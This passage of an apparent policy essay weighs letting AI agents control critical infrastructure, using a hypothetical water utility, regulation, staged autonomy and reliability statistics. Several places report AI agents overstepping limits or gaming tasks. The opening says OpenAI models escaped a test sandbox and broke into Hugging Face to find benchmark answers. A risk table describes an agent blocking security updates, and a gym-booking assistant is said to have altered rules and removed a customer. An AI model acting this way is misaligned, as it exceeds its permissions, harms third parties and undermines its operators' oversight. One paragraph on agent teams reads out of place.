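If attackers use agents that can operate around the clock, defenders will want them too. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) expects that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. Its assessment followed a test in which OpenAI's models, told to complete a hacking benchmark, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers. OpenAI had deliberately disabled some safeguards for the test. The directorate still encourages organisations to adopt agents, but it wants them to start with low-risk uses and keep human approval for high-impact actions, so it does not treat the threat as a reason to give defensive agents unrestricted permissions.

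Much of the available improvement does not depend on autonomy. The British centre judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. Lee reports that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Dragos sells such monitoring, and companies that buy it are probably better run in other ways, so the monitoring may not explain the whole gap. But when an operator needs six weeks to contain an intruder, the few minutes a person takes to approve an action are a small part of the delay.

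There are also longer delays that an agent cannot fix. The security executive John Gallagher told Sabin that attackers will keep the advantage while defence depends on budget cycles and legislation that takes years.

### The November outages

In November 2026, a run of failures at large organisations showed the risk of patching software in a hurry. AI tools had been finding flaws in widely used software, and organisations were rushing to install fixes before attackers could exploit the flaws. But a patch changes a working system and can cause it to fail.

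The clearest case is the US National Security Agency, which lost an internal classified network on 17 November during what it called routine maintenance. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed patching that followed an October alert about PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Some systems had not come back up as expected. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report Clayton's explanation along with the other failures that month:

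| Date | Organisation | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A failure during a server upgrade, and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | Patching after the PHP alert, according to Clayton |

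The link to AI is indirect, and for most of these outages it is unproven. The government and the companies have found no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack caused them, and Microsoft ruled out AI and agents as the cause of its own outage. Microsoft had started rolling out the faulty fix in the summer, months before the outage.

Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, makes a broader claim. The article cites a Washington Sun report in which sources from Wall Street and the National Security Agency told Congress that updates meant to stop AI-assisted attacks had triggered the outages. An unnamed congressional official said organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for." The claim is plausible but second-hand, and the headline goes further than the evidence. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep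 piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, instead blames decades of technical debt and underinvestment. Old systems and hurried patches could easily both be to blame, since a neglected system is more likely to break when somebody changes it.

*Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former security officials see a higher risk of downtime when organisations feel pressure to fix flaws quickly. This warning applies to infrastructure operators whether or not AI wrote the patches. An agent that installs patches within minutes would shorten the time a flaw stays open but also leave less time for testing. If hundreds of utilities used similar agents and installed the same bad patch in the same hour, the result would be a common-mode failure, in which one fault makes supposedly independent systems fail together.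 Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not quite as good at creating patches as it is at exploiting bugs.

Supporters of automation can reply that an agent could also test patches more thoroughly than a tired administrator would. They may be right, and that would be a good use for an agent. But this is a case for agents that test software on a copy of the plant's systems, where a mistake harms nobody.

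Defending a network also does not require control of the plant. At the water utility, an agent could watch network traffic and cut off a suspicious remote connection within seconds, without permission to change the chlorine dose. A fixed rule, which responds instantly and needs no AI, could protect the dose itself. If the local controller refuses any setpoint below 1.1 mg/L, an intruder at the operator's screen cannot lower the dose enough to leave the farthest street with too little chlorine. Even if the water takes 36 hours to get there, the street still receives 0.21 mg/L, just above the 0.2 minimum. An intruder who could reprogram the controller might remove the rule, so the utility would need other defences too.

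### What "unavoidable" would have to mean

Technological determinism is the view that technology largely follows its own course and shapes society regardless of what people want. Scholars mostly use the term as a criticism, but the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a limited version in the 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism*. Dafoe proposed that competition can spread a technology even if nobody wants it. If the technology brings enough economic or military advantage, the groups that adopt it will outcompete the groups that refuse, and eventually most of the surviving groups will have it.

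On this account, competition may leave few alternatives to adopting a technology over decades and across many countries, but a particular organisation deciding what to do this year can still have plenty of room to choose.

Competitive pressure to adopt agents is also stronger in some sectors than others. A company that sells power from batteries may lose money if rivals' agents trade and dispatch better, and a phone company can lose customers. A town's water utility usually has no rival its customers could switch to, so it can decline to adopt an agent without going out of business, even if the next town spends 13% less on coagulant.

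Attackers are a harder case for this reply because they supply the military competition in Dafoe's mechanism, and they threaten a utility whether or not it is a monopoly. But this competition rewards utilities that survive attacks, and a fixed limit or a disconnected modem may protect a utility as well as an agent would.

Adoption could also become unavoidable through what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change or stop it fairly cheaply, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that change has become slow and expensive.

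At the water utility, the agent might dose chlorine well for three years. In that time, two operators retire, the utility does not replace them, and the remaining operators rarely set a dose themselves. If the vendor then doubles its price, or someone discovers a fault that appears only during floods, the manager cannot simply switch the agent off, because nobody on the night shift can do its job. Lee raises a similar worry about an AI vendor disappearing in a market crash, and urges companies to keep the ability to operate without AI.

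The utility cannot do without the agent in that third year because of earlier decisions about staff and training. A manager who believes from the start that adoption is inevitable has less reason to pay for manual skills that will seem redundant, and losing those skills helps to make adoption inevitable.

The dilemma does not support a simple ban either, because an operator that never tries an agent learns little about how the agent would behave. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that people can correct later without too much difficulty or expense.

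### Rules that slowed or reversed adoption

In at least two recent cases, rules made a large difference to when and where adoption happened. They would have made little difference if adoption were unavoidable.

North American power companies have for years been largely unable to use the cloud for their most important control systems, although running software on another company's machines became routine in most industries long ago. Large parts of the power industry must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves. NERC filed the first version in August 2006. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) explains that the standards assume a power company owns and controls the hardware its critical systems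 run on, whereas in the cloud the provider does.

No standard forbids using the cloud. But Alrich writes in *Waist deep in the Big Muddy*, an industry blog post from January, that larger utilities and power producers cannot use it to run systems that monitor and operate the grid without risking violations of many requirements. NERC acknowledges that some systems cannot use the cloud and still comply, because the standards rely on physical assets, and cites a paper it published on the problem in 2019.

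NERC's standards have been slow to change. NERC is working on a parallel set, the 100-series, that companies could choose instead of the existing standards. Morgan Lewis gives the end of 2027 as the target date. According to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series*, some draft language is out for informal comment but creates no obligations yet. Even a smaller reform has taken years. In July 2024 NERC asked FERC to approve standards that support virtualization, which lets one physical machine act as several; FERC agreed in March 2026, and the standards take effect on 1 April 2028 (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions*, 2026).

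On 1 December 2026, the US Energy Department published 244 pages of voluntary guidance on using cloud services in operational technology. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* notes that the guidance leaves the compliance questions unchanged. The guidance also treats deciding to change nothing as a legitimate outcome.

So rules that nobody wrote for this purpose have held back a cheap and popular technology across a whole industry for many years. They probably restrain agents too, because most of the strongest language models run in the cloud, and a larger utility that let one operate grid equipment would presumably face the same compliance problem.

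Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* argues that this restraint has weakened security at many power companies by leaving them fewer security services to choose from. The audit findings also suggest that the restraint is incomplete, since AI tools are entering the protected networks anyway. Restraint also depends on a regulator with binding rules, and US water utilities face far fewer such rules. Sabin recounts that the Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic cybersecurity measures from them and withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

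California has partly reversed its adoption of driverless cars. Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025. A year later, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The cars in the construction closure hit nothing and nobody there was hurt, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo from freeways from 11 November 2026. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return.

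Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere else too. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its operating areas, including three outside California: Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that safety problems had now halted the company's freeway rides in California twice in 2026. A California State Assembly paper records that another company, Cruise, had earlier lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a driver.

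California has restricted driverless vehicles by function and by type without banning them all. It withdrew permission for driverless cars to use freeways, while Waymo's cars kept working on city streets. It also prohibited driverless heavy trucks for years while allowing driverless taxis, although by December 2025 it was consulting on rules to allow the trucks (FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*).

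All of these cases look like delays. NERC is making room for the cloud, California may admit the trucks, and Waymo expects to return to the freeway. None of them shows that a society can refuse a useful technology forever. But a delay of ten or twenty years is most of the working life of a water plant's controls, and it gives engineers time to collect evidence and regulators time to set conditions. Knowing what utilities will probably do in 2045 is also little help to a manager deciding about chlorine this winter.

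Reversing course was also unusually easy in Waymo's case. California issues the permits and can change them. People who had been taking driverless cars on the freeway could drive, hire a human driver or take a slower route. A utility that had laid off its operators would have no such fallback, and its regulator would hesitate to switch the agent off no matter how alarming the incident was.

### From "some adoption" to "this function"

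Suppose the manager of the water utility accepts all four claims in their reasonable form: agents are spreading, staff are retiring, the network is complicated and attackers are getting faster. The utility will then probably use some agents. To justify letting an agent set the chlorine dose, the manager would also need to show that these pressures affect chlorine dosing in particular and that no lesser measure would relieve them.

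The utility could address most of the pressures and still leave the chlorine setpoint to its operators. An agent that watches the computer network deals with faster attackers. Demand forecasts and the existing pumping agent deal with much of the complexity, provided the manager limits how long water may sit in the tanks. Help with reports and maintenance orders relieves some of the staff shortage.

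Storms are the condition most likely to lead a manager to let an agent set the chlorine dose, because a fixed setpoint may be wrong by morning. The manager would then be considering the agent because it might protect people better than the operator can alone, which is a different argument from the claim that adoption cannot be avoided. What other utilities are doing does not affect whether it would do so.

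## Adopting agents in stages and under conditions

Supporters of the third position would let an operator use an agent, starting with tasks where a mistake does little damage. Under their method, which they call graduated autonomy, the agent is allowed to do more without approval, step by step, as evidence of its reliability builds up. Its permissions can also be reduced, and some tasks may stay closed to agents permanently.

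### What six security agencies recommend

The most detailed official version is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It mainly concerns agents built on large language models and groups their risks into five categories. The last column applies each category to the hypothetical water utility.

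| Risk category | What can go wrong | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, and so does anyone who hijacks it | An attacker who takes over the pumping agent can also change the chlorine dose |
| Design and configuration | Staff set the agent up badly, for example by checking permissions only at start-up | The agent goes on using a permission that the manager withdrew on Monday |
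| Behaviour | The agent meets its goal in a way nobody wanted, such as blocking security updates to maximise uptime | Told to cut chemical costs, the agent doses at the legal minimum |
| Structural | Connected agents and tools pass errors to one another | A forecasting agent makes up a demand figure and the pumping agent acts on it |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out which component caused a bad outcome | After a week of low chlorine, staff cannot tell whether the forecast or the pumping plan was at fault |

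The agencies recommend deploying agents in phases, evaluating them continuously and reducing their autonomy after failures. An agent should stop and ask a person when it is uncertain, and the operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs to be done at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. Under this ranking, an operator should give up any savings that an agent can achieve only by making changes that are hard to undo.

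### Low-risk tasks only, or low-risk tasks first

The agencies' introduction advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". But its opening sentence says agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they "support mission-critical capabilities". Either some operators are already doing what the agencies advise against, or an agent can support a critical function while doing only low-risk work.

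The second explanation doesn't fit the rest of the document, though it can be true. An agent that summarises maintenance notes at a power station, for example, supports a critical function, and an engineer can correct a bad summary. But the agencies also recommend that high-stakes actions require agreement among several agents and a person's approval, which would be pointless if agents never took part in such actions. Their conclusion advises deploying agents incrementally, "beginning with" low-risk tasks.

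The advice as a whole makes more sense if low-risk work is a starting point rather than a permanent limit, though an operator could quote a passage to support either reading. The agencies also don't specify what evidence would justify moving an agent to riskier work, which is a serious gap in a policy that depends on stages.

### The guidance for operational technology

The May guidance covers agents in office IT. For governance in OT it refers readers to the principles that CISA and its partners published in December 2025. There are four:

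- Understand AI, including how it fails and how staff can lose manual skills by relying on it.
- Consider whether AI suits the particular job, or whether an established technology would do.
- Set up governance and testing, with clear responsibilities for the operator and its vendors.
- Build in oversight and failsafes, so that the plant can keep running when the AI fails.

CISA is blunter about language models than the May guidance is. It says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can make things up. It is less strict about AI control in general, advising operators to "limit" AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, which discourages the practice but doesn't rule it out.

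Under the testing advice, operators should begin on equipment built for testing, move to realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then try the AI in the working plant. They should also set performance and safety thresholds at which the plant goes back to non-AI control. For the water utility, this means keeping the old chlorine controller installed and making sure the night operator can still use it.

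CISA's worked example is a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The system recommends maintenance but controls nothing, so the example doesn't help much with the decision the water utility's manager faces.

### Autonomy that an agent earns

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) sum up this position when they write that autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default". Their report on agents accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They argue that as agents carry out longer chains of actions, people cannot approve every one, so they should concentrate on the risky and irreversible ones and relax approval where an agent has proved reliable.

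The report also treats deployment as a decision an operator can reverse, with criteria for releasing, updating and retracting a system. One of its examples is an Amazon Web Services scheme in which systems start under mandatory human oversight and automatically lose autonomy after a security event. Bengio and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory, and much of their evidence comes from developers' accounts of their own practices. These accounts show that companies agree on the idea of graduated autonomy, but they are much weaker evidence that it prevents accidents.

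In Carnegie's December 2026 resilience agenda, Pendleton and colleagues focus more on timing. They argue that the current investment boom could pay for the safeguards they want, but that the opportunity will not last. They also point out that AI depends on power, water and telecommunications. A power company whose agent runs in a distant data centre could lose it during the blackout it was meant to help with, which is another reason to require an on-site fallback.

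### Sorting actions at the water utility

The six agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly, but they don't give a worked example.

Impact is the harm a wrong action would do, and likelihood is the chance that the agent takes one. Reversibility is harder to judge in a physical plant. It depends on whether staff can notice and correct a mistake before it harms anyone. Cutting the chlorine dose is irreversible for practical purposes, because the change takes 30 hours to reach the farthest street.

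The manager might sort the agent's possible actions like this:

| Action | Harm if wrong | Chance of error | Can staff undo it in time? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a compliance report | Small, if someone checks it | High | Yes | A person checks and signs |
| Start a pump early to fill the tanks | Small | Low | Yes | Agent acts alone |
| Hold water in the tanks until electricity is cheaper | Large, if chlorine runs low | Moderate | Not always | Agent acts alone, up to a fixed storage time |
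| Raise the chlorine setpoint, to 1.6 mg/L at most | Small | Moderate | Yes | Agent acts alone and tells the operator |
| Lower the chlorine setpoint | Large | Moderate | No | Operator approves first |
| Switch off the interlock | Large | Very low | Perhaps not | Agent never gets permission |

The entries for chance of error are guesses, because the utility has no record of this agent doing these jobs. It would be sensible to base the rules on harm and reversibility at first, and to give the chance of error more weight as the utility builds a record.

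The agent can raise the chlorine setpoint on its own but needs an operator's approval to lower it, even though both changes use the same control. Suppose a storm washes organic matter into the river, so that only 15% of the chlorine survives the 30-hour journey to the farthest street instead of the usual 25%. At a setpoint of 1.2 mg/L, that street would get 0.18 mg/L, below the 0.2 minimum. The agent could raise the setpoint to 1.4 mg/L, which would bring the street up to 0.21, without waking anyone at four in the morning. Lowering the dose again can wait until an operator approves it.

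Waiting adds very little to the plant's chlorine costs. If the plant treats 5 million litres a day, raising the dose by 0.2 mg/L uses an extra kilogram of chlorine a day. But higher doses form more of the chlorination by-products that regulators limit, so the agent should not leave the setpoint high for months.

Sorting actions one at a time can still miss dangerous combinations. If the agent is also holding water back until electricity is cheaper, and the water takes 36 hours to arrive, only about 10% of the chlorine survives in the storm. Even at the maximum of 1.6 mg/L, the farthest street gets 0.16 mg/L. The manager therefore also needs a rule that stops cost-saving storage whenever chlorine starts disappearing faster than usual.

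### A staged release with numbers

Utah's medical pilots attach numbers to the stages. On 5 October 2026 the state began letting an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. As Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), physician review has three stages:

| Patients | What the physician does |
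|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from another company, Doctronic, renew existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then sample about 10% at random. Counting each class separately makes sense because an AI that handles one class well may still make mistakes with another. Likewise, the water utility should not let its agent set the chlorine dose just because the agent has scheduled pumps well.

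The company also cannot set its own terms. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how a rule applies to a product for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry. But Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, called the Doctronic arrangement "a flawed regulatory playbook" and urged wariness even though renewing prescriptions looks like a modest step.

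Copying these stages to a water plant would be difficult for two reasons. The first is that the relevant cases arrive slowly. A clinic can see 100 acne patients in a few weeks, but if the town has six serious storms a year, the agent would need almost 17 years to get through 100. It could get through 100 ordinary nights in just over three months, but those would provide little evidence of how it handles storms. The manager could make up for some of the missing cases by running the agent on simulated storms, or on records of past ones, if the simulation reproduces how the river and pipes behave.

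The second is that reviewing decisions afterwards works best when someone can still fix the mistakes. A physician who spots a poor choice of acne cream can tell the patient to stop using it, but an engineer who reviews last week's chlorine doses may find a mistake after the town has drunk the water. The utility could use Utah's middle stage for pump starts, but lowering the chlorine dose would have to stay in the first stage for much longer, perhaps permanently.

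### Which conditions are law

Most of these conditions are voluntary. CISA states that its principles impose no requirements, and the Singapore Consensus is a scientific document without legal force.

The European Union has gone furthest towards binding rules. Its AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties on high-risk systems, which include risk management and testing, were due to apply to infrastructure from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

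Many infrastructure agents may fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. In critical infrastructure, the high-risk class covers safety components, which the Act's preamble describes as systems that protect people or infrastructure but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". An agent that watches for unsafe chlorine levels at a water plant fits that description, but one that sets the everyday dose might not, because the plant cannot run properly without dosing. Mistakes by the dosing agent could still do more harm.

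The Act is also poorly suited to graduated autonomy. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it is deployed and fairly stable risks afterwards. An agent that gains permissions every year breaks both assumptions, so an assessment from its first year may describe a much more limited system than the one running the plant in its fourth year.

In the US, Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act requires anyone who deploys an AI system that controls a critical infrastructure facility to have a risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. This duty is light, and it leaves the operator to decide whether to adopt agents in stages. California's SB 833, the human-approval bill for state agencies, stalled in committee in August 2026. An American water utility could therefore skip most of the stages in this section without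 breaking a law written for AI.

### Whether the stages only go up

Critics who oppose giving agents control roles doubt that operators will stick to the stages. Giving an agent more autonomy saves money and staff time straight away, but reversing that step, even where the plan allows it, is much harder because operators must find people to do the work again.

A scenario from the six agencies shows how this can happen. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to avoid friction and checks its permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on it, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool can then approve payments, although nobody decided to take a large risk. Bengio and colleagues also cite a finding by Anthropic that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives users reasons to provide less of it. In the trade press, HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*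 argues that competitive pressure is already disrupting the slow cycle of testing and gradual integration that essential services used to follow.

At the water utility, the agent might raise the dose correctly for a dry year. The manager then lets it lower the setpoint to 1.1 mg/L without approval, and to 1.0 mg/L after another quiet year. Each step looks reasonable given the agent's record, but that record includes almost no storms.

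The utility can make this less likely by writing down the conditions for each stage before the agent starts, including how many storms it must handle and which errors would send it back a stage. It can also make each permission expire after a year, so that the manager has to justify renewing it rather than somebody else having to argue for removing it. A regulator that had to approve each increase, as in Utah, would be a stronger check, because the utility can rewrite its own rules. None of this removes the cost pressure, so the objection seems to me the more serious of the two.

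### Whether the conditions cancel the benefit

People who want faster adoption object that an agent under this many conditions is hardly worth having. If the agent proposes a dose change every 15 minutes and each takes three minutes to check, an operator who previously left the setpoint alone would make 32 checks in an eight-hour night shift. Those checks would take 96 minutes, a fifth of the shift. Google's staff had the same problem with the cooling model's recommendations in 2016.

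The conditions remove more of an agent's benefit when that benefit comes from actions that need approval. In the storm example, the agent helps by raising the dose, which it may do without approval, so the town keeps nearly all the protection. An agent bought to save chemicals helps mostly by lowering the dose, which needs approval, so the rule would cancel much of the saving. The six agencies accept that loss when they rank reversibility above efficiency. The ranking is harder to defend where delay is dangerous, for example if an agent must wait for a busy operator's approval to isolate a burst main.

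The fixed costs are a bigger problem for small organisations. CISA's governance advice involves senior leaders, OT and IT specialists, and a cybersecurity team, but the hypothetical utility has five operators. If it spends $60,000 a year on coagulant, the 13% saving that RL Core reports at Drayton Valley would be worth $7,800, which is unlikely to pay for test equipment, monitoring and regular audits. Neighbouring utilities could share some of that expense, but each would still have to test the agent against its own river, tanks and pipes.

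## How reliable agents are, and whether it can be shown in advance

Graduated autonomy depends on evidence that an agent is reliable, but the six security agencies that recommend it do not specify how much evidence is enough. Safety engineers have used numerical targets for decades and can calculate how much operating experience each target requires. For an agent in a control role, it is usually more than one plant can collect.

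### What safety engineers count as reliable

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as cutting power to a dosing pump when chlorine gets too high. It counts dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to work when needed. A system that stops the pump for no reason is a nuisance, but not a dangerous failure.

The standard has four safety integrity levels. For equipment that works continuously, level 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Each level is ten times stricter than the one below, so level 4 allows fewer than one per 100 million hours. For equipment that has to act no more than once a year, the standard instead limits the chance that it fails when needed, which must be below 1 in 10 at level 1 and below 1 in 10,000 at level 4.

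Testing a single relay against these limits would take thousands of years, so engineers calculate its failure rate from the records of very many similar relays. Software does not wear out, so the standard instead prescribes methods for designing and checking it, which get more demanding at each level.

Neither route suits an agent built on a large AI model, because its parts have no failure records and engineers cannot review billions of learned numbers as they would a few hundred lines of control code. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires, and that existing technical standards for AI are mostly designed for office IT. The remaining option is to run the agent and count its failures.

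### The rule of three

An agent that has run for *n* hours without a failure may be very reliable or may have been lucky. The rule of three gives the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with that record.

If failures occur independently at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−*rn*), where e is about 2.718. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. Setting the probability at 5% and solving for *r* gives:

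e^(−*rn*) = 0.05

*rn* = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

An agent with a true failure rate above 3/*n* per hour would have less than a 5% chance of running for *n* hours without a failure. Engineers therefore take *n* hours without a failure as support, at 95% confidence, for a rate no higher than 3/*n*. The same rule works for separate attempts, so 300 attempts without a failure support a failure rate of at most 1 in 100.

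To support a rate of one failure per 10,000 hours, the hypothetical water utility would need 30,000 hours of operation without a failure, or 3.4 years. That rate is ten times the limit for level 1. To support the level 3 limit of one failure per 10 million hours, it would need about 3,400 years.

| Target: at most one failure per | IEC 61508 level | Clean running time, one unit | Clean running time, 1,000 identical units |
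|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | Below level 1 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 100,000 hours | 1 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 million hours | 2 | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10 million hours | 3 | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 100 million hours | 4 | 34,000 years | 34 years |

A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the utility would need 5.4 years instead of 3.4 to support the weakest target in the table.

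The rule also limits what a short trial can show. Yokogawa's controller ran a distillation column for 35 days (840 hours) in 2022. Even if nothing went wrong, that trial alone could not support a claim better than one failure per 280 hours, or about one every 12 days. The years of use since then are much better evidence.

### Why a clean record can mislead

The formula holds only if the agent stays the same, every hour is equally demanding, and failures are independent. Agents in infrastructure are likely to violate all three conditions.

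Suppose the vendor updates the model every three months, so no version runs for more than about 2,190 hours. If each update counts as a new agent and the evidence has to start again, the best claim the utility can support is one failure per 730 hours, or once a month. Experience with the old version still has some value when an update is small, but someone has to argue that the change does not matter, which is difficult to check with a learned model. Leaving the model unchanged does not fully solve the problem either. CISA describes model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as it meets data unlike its training data, for example after a change to the plant's process.

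Rare conditions are a bigger problem for the calculation. In 3.4 years the town has about 20 serious storms. An agent that mishandles one storm in ten has a 12% chance of getting through all 20 without a mistake. It would fail about once in 14,600 hours on average, which meets the target of one failure per 10,000 hours, even though it would fail in a tenth of the situations the manager wanted it for. To show that the agent mishandles no more than one storm in 100, the utility would need 300 storms, which would take 50 years.

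A reliability record also misses any failure that nobody notices. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) discussed an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. A log of completed tasks would count this as a success. Similarly, if chlorine on the farthest street falls to 0.15 mg/L for a few hours overnight and nobody takes a sample there, the utility will record those hours as clean.

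### When identical agents fail together

Running 1,000 identical units is the only practical way to reach the stricter targets, but it works only if the units fail independently. A thousand plants that use the same model share its flaws. If they also lie in the same river basin, a storm that hits them all is closer to one test than to 1,000.

Common-mode failure also affects how much harm a given failure rate does to the public. If 1,000 water plants each failed independently once per 10 million hours, one of them would fail about every 14 months on average, and neighbouring towns could send drinking water. If a shared fault caused all the failures, the average rate could be the same, but all 1,000 towns would lose safe water at once.

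Agents within one plant can share flaws too. Suppose one agent forecasts demand and another checks the forecast before the pumps start. If both run on the same model, the second may miss the mistakes the first tends to make.

A water utility would run a handful of agents, not 256, so the network figures may not apply to it. The first result is more worrying because a single teammate was enough. Suppose one agent forecasts demand and another checks the forecast before the pumps start. If the checker sees the forecaster skip a step without consequence, the two may start skipping steps together. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this, and multiplying their separate error rates would make the pair look far safer than it is.

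### What AI benchmarks measure

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are rapidly improving in the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

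Even so, a 24-hour horizon would mean that an agent fails about half the time on tasks that would take a person 24 hours, not that it could run a plant for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Dosing chlorine all year is mostly work of this kind, because the agent makes the same short decision over and over. If it decides every 15 minutes, it makes about 35,000 decisions a year, and with a success rate of 99.9%, about 35 of them would be wrong. The manager needs to know how often the agent gets a short task wrong, which a time horizon does not measure.

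METR does not publish horizons at 99% success. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, the same number the rule of three gives. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors, because if 2% were broken, no model could score above 98% and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. METR adds that some work where reliability is critical and results are hard to check is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

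The tasks need to be diverse because an agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same ones. METR tested an agent using GPT-5, a 2025 model, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Testers could therefore run one simulated storm 300 times, see 300 successes and learn nothing about how the agent would handle a different storm.

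The horizons are also imprecise and come mostly from tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that one kind of systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, as some older control systems might require.

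Real work seems to be harder than benchmarks too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside two AI companies. He found that at 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Those companies' researchers do messy work that changes from week to week, so the gap might be smaller for a narrow dosing job.

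Agents do seem to be getting more reliable. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar upward trend, because the 50% and 80% trends have been so alike. An agent may well become reliable enough for a control role before anyone can demonstrate it, and an operator would have no good way to tell when that had happened.

### An agent that decides when to reboot a plant

Simulations can include storms and attacks that rarely happen at a real plant. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) built an agent that defends an industrial network and decides for itself when to restart the equipment. It uses reinforcement learning and has no language model.

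Le and Stadler, of KTH Royal Institute of Technology, built a software replica of a small plant with two water tanks, two controllers that manage them and three supervisory computers. The attacker starts inside the office network and tries to reach the tanks. The agent cannot see the attacker. Every 30 seconds it receives six counts of network traffic and chooses to do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process or reset everything. A reset shuts the attacker out by changing credentials and addresses, but it can interrupt the plant.

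The agent learned from a scoring system that deducts 10 points for every period in which a tank is under the attacker's influence, 3 for resetting a tank's process and 2 for resetting a computer. It therefore tends to accept a brief interruption rather than leave a tank under the attacker's influence. Le and Stadler chose these weights, but in a real plant the right ones would change from hour to hour. Restarting a chlorine controller might be harmless on a calm afternoon but harmful during a storm, and the agent cannot distinguish the two situations because it reads only traffic counts.

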